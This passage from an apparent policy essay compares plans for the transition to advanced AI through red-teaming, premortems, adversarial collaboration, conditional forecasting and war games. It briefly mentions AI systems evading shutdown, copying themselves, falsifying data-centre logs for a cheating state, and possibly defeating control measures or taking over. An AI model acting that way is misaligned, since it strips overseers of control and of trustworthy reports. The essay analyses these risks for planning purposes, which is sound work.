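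Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, measured how well 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Each person had only some of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate, but groups whose members began with different favourites did better, even when every favourite was wrong. A red team for Plan A should therefore include people who actually prefer Plan S or a race.

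The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for his widely repeated claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the study doesn't support this because it didn't test whether people's explanations were correct. Participants explained events that were either certain or merely possible, and set in either the past or the future. They gave fuller explanations when the event was certain, but setting it in the past made little difference. This does suggest telling planners that the plan has failed, rather than that it might fail.

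In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem by having 178 people review a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than methods such as listing its pros and cons did. This is good if they were overconfident. But if a premortem makes people less confident in whatever plan they apply it to, holding one only for Plan A will make Plan A look worse than its rivals.

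The results for analysis of competing hypotheses are disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Some of the analysts were trained in the method and told to use it, but they skipped some of the steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported that the analysts who didn't use the method were slightly more accurate. The researchers got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Reviewers of AI plans could easily do the same with their own estimates.

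These experiments all used problems that people could finish in a few hours, and the researchers already knew the answers to some of them. Planning for superintelligence is much harder, and nobody has the answers. Still, it seems reasonable to expect argument between people who really disagree to help there too, and trying it takes little effort.

### How Team B overcorrected

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved three outside teams to check the agency's estimates of Soviet military power, which critics thought were too relaxed. The teams examined the same intelligence as the CIA's own analysts. The name "Team B" usually refers to the team led by the historian Richard Pipes, which studied Soviet objectives. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and that the CIA had badly underestimated the threat.

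Team B had access to secret material and didn't depend on the analysts it was criticising. Some of its criticism was fair, such as that analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But the organisers had picked people who already took a dark view of the Soviet Union. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the team represented only one segment of opinion.

The team expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that the Americans had failed to notice, an argument that treats a lack of evidence as no less alarming than evidence.

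According to Anne Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), a later CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their forces. Team B had therefore pushed up estimates that were already too high, and nobody had set up a team to argue for lower ones.

### Attacking every plan equally

Even a good red team can distort a ranking if it attacks only one plan. Suppose Plans A and S each carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, but their supporters estimate both at 20%. A red team spends a month on Plan A and finds flaws that raise the estimate for that plan to 28%. This estimate is now more accurate, but Plan S looks safer by 8 percentage points even though the two plans are equally dangerous.

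The distortion can also favor Plan A. If its supporters use the month to repair it, they might reduce its true risk to 25%. A reviewer who then prefers it to Plan S is partly rewarding the attention it has received. That is fine if the reviewer has to choose today, but a month's work might have improved Plan S even more.

A fair exercise would give the same time and skill to attacking each plan, including the baseline. Teams differ in how harsh they are, so they should rotate. With three teams, the schedule could look like this:

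| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan D (baseline) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
| Round 2 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 1 |
| Round 3 | Team 3 | Team 1 | Team 2 |

A harsh team then affects all three plans by roughly the same amount. Each plan's supporters should also get equal time to reply and fix their plan.

The reviewers should mark whether each objection applies to one plan or to all of them, and estimate how much risk it adds to each. An objection that adds 10 points of risk to every plan can't change their order, but one that adds 10 points to Plan A and 25 to Plan D is a reason to prefer Plan A, even if somebody raised it against Plan A.

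Secret AI projects may be an example. Critics of Plan A worry that a country could reach superintelligence with a small hidden cluster of chips. Kokotajlo replies that if a hidden cluster could do this in two years, the big companies, with vastly more chips, could probably do it in a few months. Someone who fears the hidden cluster should therefore fear the default race even more.

Regulators' mistakes also need to be compared across plans. Under any plan that ends in superintelligence, regulators could approve a dangerous AI. Kokotajlo argues that this is more likely under plans other than A and S, because the regulators would know less or the companies would be regulating themselves. Plan S avoids the problem while the halt lasts.

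### The "dry tinder" objection to Plan A

Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His objection begins with an analogy in which a city stops a fire at its gates. To study the fire and later guide it safely through the city, the citizens put up huge buildings made of dry tinder. If the fire gets in, these buildings will make it spread much faster.

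The tinder is mostly compute, because Plan A holds back algorithms from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's own figures that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040.

How much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down depends on the effect of compute on AI research. If ten times the compute makes an explosion s times faster, a hundredfold increase makes it s² times faster and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it s⁴ times faster. Davidson uses s = 5. The AI Futures Project's own estimates are about 3, which Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, and about 6. For an explosion that would originally have taken a year, these figures imply:

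| Speed-up from 10 times the compute | Length if the deal breaks in 2033 | Length if it breaks in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that compute can't speed up everything. An experiment that takes a week to give a result will still take a week with more chips. If such waiting made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take at least 18 days however much compute there was. That would still leave governments very little time to react.

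Banned algorithms could accumulate too. Under Plan A, researchers publish new methods, and the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could start using all the banned ones at once. The number of countries and companies with enough compute for a rapid explosion would also grow, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. Davidson has three doubts about it.

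The victim might not detect the cheating in time. If an explosion takes two weeks, a delay of several days could be fatal. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would catch cheating sooner than occasional inspections would, because research data centres would publish their logs continuously and rival companies and governments would read them. However, a cheater with millions of expert-level AIs might be able to falsify the logs.

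The victim might also be unable to destroy the chips quickly enough. A cheater could secretly disable the shutdown switches and send troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing the chips.

Davidson worries most that a country that had been cheated wouldn't want to carry out its threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each country is afraid to attack when the other would strike back. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal. If the US cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the American data centres, and the US would do the same in return. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of both economies.

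China might even fall further behind by enforcing the deal. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%. Each country would also keep some older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and these would be split as compute was before the deal, with 8% for China and 80% for the US. Destroying everything else would therefore increase America's compute from less than twice China's to ten times as much.

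Kokotajlo agrees that destroying data centres would have an enormous cost, but he wants it to, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He accepts that governments might be "too chicken" to act. He imagines a new American president who lets companies start an intelligence explosion after some real progress on alignment, while other countries are uneasy but not frightened enough to stop it. He still thinks this would be better than the default, because people would have had several more years to study the danger, and other governments would presumably have acted if it had looked extreme.

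This reply is only partly convincing. More time for alignment research could make even a fast explosion safer than a slow one in 2030. But a government's failure to act doesn't show that the danger is small. As the economy comes to depend on AI, the cost of enforcement will rise, and a government may put up with risks in 2038 that it would have acted on in 2032. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

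### Chips or algorithms?

Davidson also proposed banning new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, the racers would first have to build their extra compute, which takes time. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative to Plan A and said he would be very happy with it.

They agree that its main drawback is the pressure it would put on developers to use more efficient designs that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. With plenty of compute, developers can instead use large models that reason in ordinary language. Kokotajlo adds that a safe method might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. A world that was still building data centres could supply the extra compute within a year or two, but under a ban on new ones, progress would become ten times slower. He also suspects that new kinds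 of AI are more likely to be misaligned than larger versions of existing ones. Algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, so progress would leak to secret projects.

Both men appeal to reversibility but draw opposite conclusions. Davidson leans towards starting with algorithms because governments could allow more data centres later but would hate to demolish ones they had already built. Kokotajlo prefers to start with chips because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. Their disagreement depends on whether governments would find it harder to give up valuable chips or to stop people using a known method. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

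### Does it count against Plans S and D too?

Plan S could have much the same problem. It lets people go on using existing models, so companies might keep building data centres to run them. If the halt collapsed after ten years, the race would resume with all of that compute. Plan S bans research into algorithms, so there would be fewer unused ones, but the plan would also need some way of limiting or destroying chips.

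The earlier comparison of Plans A and S assumed a 60% risk of catastrophe if the halt broke down. Suppose a build-up of chips raised this to 80%, while the risk if the halt lasted stayed at 5%. To match Plan A's lowest estimated risk of 15%, the halt would need an 87% chance of lasting instead of 82%. To match the highest estimate of 30%, it would need 67% instead of 55%. Limiting chip production would avoid much of the added risk, but it would make Plan S more expensive and perhaps harder to agree on.

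Plan D has no deal to break. If an intelligence explosion begins around 2030, the companies will have had less time to accumulate compute, so this part of the objection favours Plan D over Plan A. But the objection also applies to Plan D if AI progress stalls for a while. Another reader of the forum version argued that today's language models may not be able to start an explosion soon, but that the money going into them is funding a massive build-up of chips. If somebody discovered a much better algorithm in 2036, all those chips would be available, without inspectors, shutdown switches or an agreement about what to do.

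How much the objection matters also depends on how dangerous the default is, as Davidson himself says. Suppose that Plan A has a 5% risk of catastrophe if the deal holds and a 90% risk if it breaks down and a very fast race follows. If b is the chance of such a breakdown, Plan A's risk is

0.05(1 − b) + 0.9b.

Someone who puts the risk under Plan D at 60% should prefer Plan A unless b is above about 65%, while someone who puts it at 10% should prefer Plan D once b is above about 6%. The dry tinder objection could therefore change the choice of an optimist about the default race but not a pessimist's, even if they agree about everything that would happen after the deal broke down.

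## What happens when rival planners work through their disagreement together?

When Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about dry tinder, one published an objection and the other replied, as is usual. They could instead have tried adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under rules and tests they accept in advance. Psychologists developed the method for arguments about experiments, and forecasters have since used it on AI risk. Rival planners could use it on their plans.

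### A dispute about bank tellers

In the 1980s the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they helped to set. Erez thought they did, Latham thought it made little difference, and both had studies to support them, as SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best* recounts. They designed four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Thirteen years later Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented this method, adversarial collaboration, as new. Locke wrote to tell them that it wasn't, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

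Their own dispute was about Linda, the woman most people think is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was partly to blame. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone who is either, and a person who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way could sensibly give a higher number than for "bank tellers". He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread. He predicted that the mistake would then disappear, but Daniel Kahneman expected it to persist.

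Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description, and different students judged each description. Their average answers were:

| Other descriptions on the page | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right in the first experiment. Hertwig thought the extra description might be interfering, so he asked for a version without it, and this time he was right. Kahneman then asked for a version with five extra descriptions, and the mistake came back. Neither had expected the extra descriptions to matter.

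They still disagreed about the reason. Kahneman thought that people who compare several descriptions judge by resemblance, while people who see only one read it more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra descriptions had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for his own phrase almost unchanged. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the mistake under some conditions.

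### The rules

Mellers and colleagues drew up a protocol from this experience. Combined with a first step that organisers of later projects have used, it goes roughly like this:

1. Each side summarises the other's view until the other side accepts the summary as fair.
2. Both sides choose an arbiter they trust, who settles arguments about the design and controls the data.
3. They agree on a test that could change both sides' minds, at least a little.
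4. Each side gives the arbiter its predictions and says how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
5. They run the test, having accepted in advance that it will be inconclusive. Each side can then propose one more.
6. They publish together by an agreed deadline. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, of a fixed length.

The fourth step stops people from misremembering what they predicted. The arbiter can also publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate, so a side that dislikes the results can't block their publication.

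### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory gives an essential role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Supporters of both theories helped decide in advance what would count as passing or failing. Neutral researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for up to a second and a half.

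Both theories failed an important test. The workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears. The researchers found the first but not the second, although they did find such bursts in other parts of the brain. Integrated information theory predicts that certain areas at the back of the brain will stay synchronised for as long as the picture is visible, but they synchronised only briefly. (The theory did pass its test on how long the activity itself lasts.)

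Both sides had approved the methods beforehand, so neither could easily blame the methods for an unwelcome result. But the experiment didn't settle which theory is right. It tested where and when the brain does certain things, so supporters could revise those details and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theory. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and let each side publish its own interpretation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice.

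The choice of test can also limit what anyone learns. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that other theories make some of the same predictions, so a failed prediction counts against every theory that makes it. And if every theory has to predict the result of the same experiment, researchers may end up testing something peripheral to all of them, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*.

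Rival planners could easily pick a test that doesn't help them choose between their plans. For example, they might agree to test whether inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, because everybody has an opinion about that. If the inspectors failed, it would count against nearly every plan that limits compute, but it wouldn't show which of those plans was best. A better test would target an assumption that one plan depends on and its rival doesn't make.

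### Do people change their minds?

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". None of the scholars thought the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves.

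Nearly all the survey respondents would do it again, and most thought the research was better than their usual work. However, all of them had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey probably missed the worst experiences.

### Sceptics and worriers

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried the method on the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the concerned group were specialists, including AI safety researchers.

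For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change was unrelated to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the public and policymakers had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

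Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

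Much of the disagreement was about later events. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. Events by 2030 are unlikely to settle that argument.

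The institute's forecasters also disagree less about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on the 38 near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament that could be checked by mid-2025. Their records therefore don't show which group to believe about 2100.

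Since 2025 the institute has surveyed a larger panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both groups expected AI to matter more than they had nine months earlier, but 74% of panellists had changed their rating by no more than one point on a ten-point scale of technological importance.

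Some of their near-term forecasts already look too cautious. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could do tasks of 3.1 hours.

### Which observations can close a gap?

There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are hard to find. Two people who agree on how likely an observation is can't expect it to bring them closer on average. If c is the chance of seeing it, then

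gap now = c × gap if they see it + (1 − c) × gap if they don't.

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and an optimist puts it at 2%, and both see a 50% chance that testers will catch an AI evading shutdown before 2030. The pessimist would move to 30% if testers caught one and to 10% if they didn't, while the optimist would move to 3% or 1%. The gap between them, now 18 points, would grow to 27 or shrink to 9, so on average it would stay at 18.

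Now suppose the pessimist thinks the observation is 80% likely and the optimist thinks it is only 10% likely. If the testers caught such an AI, the pessimist would go to 24% and the optimist to 11%, shrinking the gap to 13 points. If they didn't, the pessimist would go to 4% and the optimist to 1%, shrinking it to 3. People who want to resolve a disagreement should therefore look for events whose likelihood they dispute.

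### The joint statement

The *AI 2027* team looked for such events with two of their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI without aligning it.

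In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop trying to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, drafted a statement of what they had in common, and both teams revised it until they accepted every point. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

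They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that things would be far from normal if it arrived within the next decade. On policy, both teams thought that:

- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- AI shouldn't control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons
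- developers should be more open about safety and let independent auditors test their systems
- governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing
- a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous

They still disagreed about when strong AGI would come. The three signatories from the *AI 2027* team had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers couldn't build it in a lab, because it would need to learn from the real world over a long period. They expected humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The teams also disagreed about whether AI that automates AI research would improve explosively, and whether control measures would still work on superhuman AI.

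People who disagree about almost everything else can still share a mistake. Both teams expected that AI still wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it was already making major ones in mathematics.

The statement is useful for comparing plans because it separates measures both teams support from those that depend on their long-term forecasts. Independent audits, for example, could be part of a slowdown or of a more careful race. But the teams didn't test anything. And since they expected similar things over the next few years, they had little reason to think events would soon lead them to agree. They said they were still working on ways to tell early which team's forecast was coming true.

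### Using the method on plans

Suppose a supporter of Plan A, the verified slowdown, meets a supporter of Plan S, the worldwide halt. They first agree on which outcomes to forecast, such as an AI takeover or a world war by 2060, and define them clearly enough that a stranger could tell whether they had happened. Each then forecasts every outcome under every plan, including the default race. Their total estimates of the risk of catastrophe might look like this:

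| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter of Plan A | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Supporter of Plan S | 30% | 13% | 60% |

The two supporters agree about the race, so they don't need to argue about it. If both accept the earlier assumption of a 5% risk under Plan S if the halt lasts and 60% if it breaks down, their estimates in the middle column differ only because Plan A's supporter gives the halt a 45% chance of lasting and Plan S's supporter gives it 85%.

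The planners can't wait decades to see who is right, so each names an earlier observation that would reverse their ranking of the plans. Suppose the US and China have signed a small agreement that lets inspectors into a few data centres. Plan A's supporter thinks there is a 60% chance that one of the governments will turn inspectors away by the end of 2029, and Plan S's supporter thinks the chance is 10%.

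If either government turns them away, Plan S's supporter will lower their estimate of the chance of a lasting halt to 40%. That raises their estimate of Plan S's risk to 38%, so they will switch to Plan A. If neither government turns them away, Plan A's supporter will raise their estimate of the chance of a lasting halt to 85%. That lowers their estimate of Plan S's risk to 13%, so they will switch to Plan S. In both cases, the two supporters will end up preferring the same plan.

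This assumes that the news wouldn't change what they think of Plan A, but it probably would, since Plan A also relies on inspections. They should therefore say in advance how they would revise both columns. They also need a second question in case the governments never sign the agreement.

An arbiter should keep the dated forecasts, because people's views also shift for other reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Such revisions are reasonable, but they make it easy to forget what someone once said would change their mind.

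### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

The forecasts in that table are conditional because each assumes a particular plan. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a catastrophe conditional on "this question resolving positively". A forecast of this kind states what someone would believe after learning that an event had happened. If the event is that governments adopted a plan, the forecaster would also learn something about the world in which they adopted it.

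Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Alignment is hard in 500 of them and easy in the other 500. Governments are much more likely to agree to a slowdown when alignment is hard, because they have seen more frightening accidents. The table gives the number of catastrophes:

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | All futures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments slow down | 120 of 300 | 2 of 50 | 122 of 350 (35%) |
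| Governments race | 120 of 200 | 45 of 450 | 165 of 650 (25%) |

A forecaster who knew all this would correctly give a 35% risk if governments slow down and 25% if they race. Yet slowing down reduces the risk in both kinds of future, from 60% to 40% when alignment is hard and from 10% to 4% when it is easy. It looks worse overall only because governments mostly choose it when alignment is hard.

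The error can also go the other way. If Plan A would be adopted only by unusually wise governments, a forecast that assumes adoption makes the plan look better than it is, because some of the good results would come from the governments' wisdom.

More accurate forecasters wouldn't solve this problem. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks whether they can do as well on conditional ones. If they can, planners could cheaply get forecasts for hundreds of versions of each plan. But a perfect conditional forecaster would still answer 35% and 25% in the example above.

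One solution is to forecast each plan's results separately for the case where alignment is hard and the case where it is easy, then give those two cases the same weights for every plan. If each case gets a weight of 50%, the slowdown has a 22% risk and the race has a 35% risk.

Another approach is to change the question so that the choice of plan gives no evidence about the world. For example, planners could be asked, "Suppose that in 2029 the US and Chinese governments can't decide between a slowdown and a race, and let a coin toss decide. What is the risk of catastrophe if the coin lands on the slowdown, and what is it if it lands on the race?" The answers apply only to futures in which the governments are undecided, but a campaign is most likely to make a difference in those futures.

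## What can war games show about rival plans?

The success of a plan for the AI transition depends on how other people respond to it. Supporters of Plan A and Plan S can forecast whether China would turn inspectors away, but they can also ask people to play the Chinese government and watch what the players do. A war game is a simulation in which people play opposing or independent actors and their decisions shape what happens. An exercise in which teams only prepare and present strategies, such as the Eisenhower administration's Project Solarium, isn't a war game, because nobody plays the other side. Armed forces have used war games for centuries, and researchers have recently begun using them for AI.

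### How a war game runs

The organisers choose the actors and give each one to a player or a team. A game about Plan A would need the US and Chinese governments, a few AI companies and perhaps someone to play the AI systems. Each team gets a briefing on its goals, its resources and the situation. The briefings differ, because the US wouldn't know everything that goes on in a Chinese data centre.

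The game then runs in turns, each of which might represent a few days or a couple of years. Teams negotiate and choose their moves, sometimes in secret. Umpires work out the results (gamers call this adjudication) and tell each team only what it would learn in reality. The next turn starts from there. After the game, the players explain their decisions in a debrief.

Games differ most in their adjudication. Suppose the team playing China secretly builds a data centre in breach of a treaty.

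- In a seminar game, the players discuss what would happen, and the facilitator either decides or moves the discussion on.
- In a matrix game, the Chinese team gives reasons why it should succeed, such as that the site is hidden under a power station. The other teams give reasons why it should fail. An umpire weighs the arguments, sets the odds and usually rolls dice.
- In a rules-based game, the umpire looks up the answer. The rules might give inspectors a 30% chance of finding a hidden site each year, however well anybody argues.

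In a seminar game, players can make moves that nobody wrote rules for, but the result depends heavily on who is running it. Written rules make games easier to repeat and compare, though bad rules will mislead everyone in the same way each time.

### What kind of knowledge a game gives

Rubel (2006), who chaired the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge gained from war games "indicative" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He thinks a game can point to possible events and to likely causes and effects, but can't prove or truly predict anything. Too much about war is unknown for anyone to model it fully, so people still need judgement to apply what they learn from a game.

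Some of what happens in a war game is an error. Rubel calls a defect in the simulation an "artifact" if it distorts cause and effect, as when an umpire reads the wrong table. Players cause artifacts too. They tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because nobody dies and they face no consequences after the last move. Many AI games probably have this problem. If the game ends when somebody builds superintelligence, a team that breaks a treaty on the last turn never has to face its former partners.

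Adjudication also affects what people can conclude from a game. When umpires strictly follow good rules, analysts can trace the outcome back to its causes. When umpires use their own judgement, they sometimes decide what situation the organisers need next and invent the events that lead to it. Rubel thinks such games can reveal flaws in a plan but can't show who would win. If an event produces only a record of what people said, insiders call it a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table"), and Rubel doesn't count it as a war game.

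Rubel watched one game go wrong in 2000, when the Naval War College was testing whether computer networks would help commanders decide faster. A small group played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly and aggressively. The US side struck first and won a crushing victory, which the organisers credited to the networks. Rubel thought the unrealistic leadership had made that conclusion worthless. A game about Plan A could mislead people in the same way if the umpires had the US president approve every step of the treaty without a fight in Congress.

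### Four military games

*Trends in Modern War Gaming* credits William McCarty Little, who joined the Naval War College faculty in 1887, with developing two-sided games there. Between the world wars, students at the college fought Japan in games well over a hundred times, moving model ships around a floor while umpires worked out the damage from tables.

One question was whether the fleet should sail straight from Hawaii to rescue the Philippines. The games repeatedly indicated that it would first need bases on islands along the way, in the Marshalls, Carolines and Marianas. According to Rubel, many officers didn't want to hear this, so supporters of the direct route had the most influence until the mid-1930s. In the actual war, the navy advanced from island to island.

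These games come close to a comparison of two plans, and many different players reached similar results. But the ships, rules and scenarios changed over the years, so nobody ran a controlled test. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that nothing in the Pacific war had surprised the navy except kamikaze attacks. That was an exaggeration, because Japan's long-range torpedoes had also badly surprised the navy.

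In September 1964 senior officials and officers played the war game SIGMA II-64 at the Pentagon. The US team gradually increased its bombing of North Vietnam to make the North stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The team playing North Vietnam sent more troops south instead, and the US team eventually committed ground forces. The US began the real bombing campaign in March 1965, and events followed much the same course.

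The game gave a good warning about gradual escalation, and the government didn't heed it. But the game wasn't a sufficient basis for ranking the alternatives. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, wanted a much heavier attack from the start. The failure of one plan in one game doesn't show that his would have worked, or that withdrawing would have been better.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was far bigger, involving more than 13,000 participants and costing about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle so the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the fleet. They later made him reveal his air defences and forbade him to shoot down aircraft carrying American troops,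 and he gave up his command in protest.

The organisers of Millennium Challenge had a practical reason to restart the game, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing. Restoring a ship can also make a game more accurate. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires revived a carrier that had sunk in their war game, and historians often cite this as arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires, because the ship had sunk after a very lucky dice roll for a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He thinks the planners' real mistake was ignoring a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet, as they later did. The organisers of Millennium Challenge could have restored the American fleet and still taken the surprise attack seriously. But once they restricted Van Riper's moves, an American victory was no evidence that the American plan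 worked.

The fourth game is the best model for comparing AI plans. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The First Battle of the Next War* in 2023. Its researchers played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, using rules based on military history and research. They varied assumptions such as whether the US could use its bases in Japan and whether certain missiles could hit ships.

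In most of the games, the US, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. Repeating the game helped the researchers identify conditions necessary for a successful defence, including American access to the bases in Japan.

The researchers chose how often to use each set of assumptions, so the share of games that China lost isn't the probability that it would lose a war. The games also couldn't show which policy would best deter an invasion, because every game began with one.

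### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge have been developing Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, since the late 2010s. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and in it a team can take two policy actions of any kind and divide its research effort between possible advances in AI. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then works out the results from the teams' budgets, their scores for military, cyber and "soft" power, and sometimes dice. The most advanced systems in the game change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys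 one, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

The facilitators noticed several patterns:

- Companies nearly always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it near the end.
- In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever took it.
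- Teams constantly stole models and research secrets, and a late theft could suddenly change who was ahead.
- The side that was losing the race sometimes attacked the leader.
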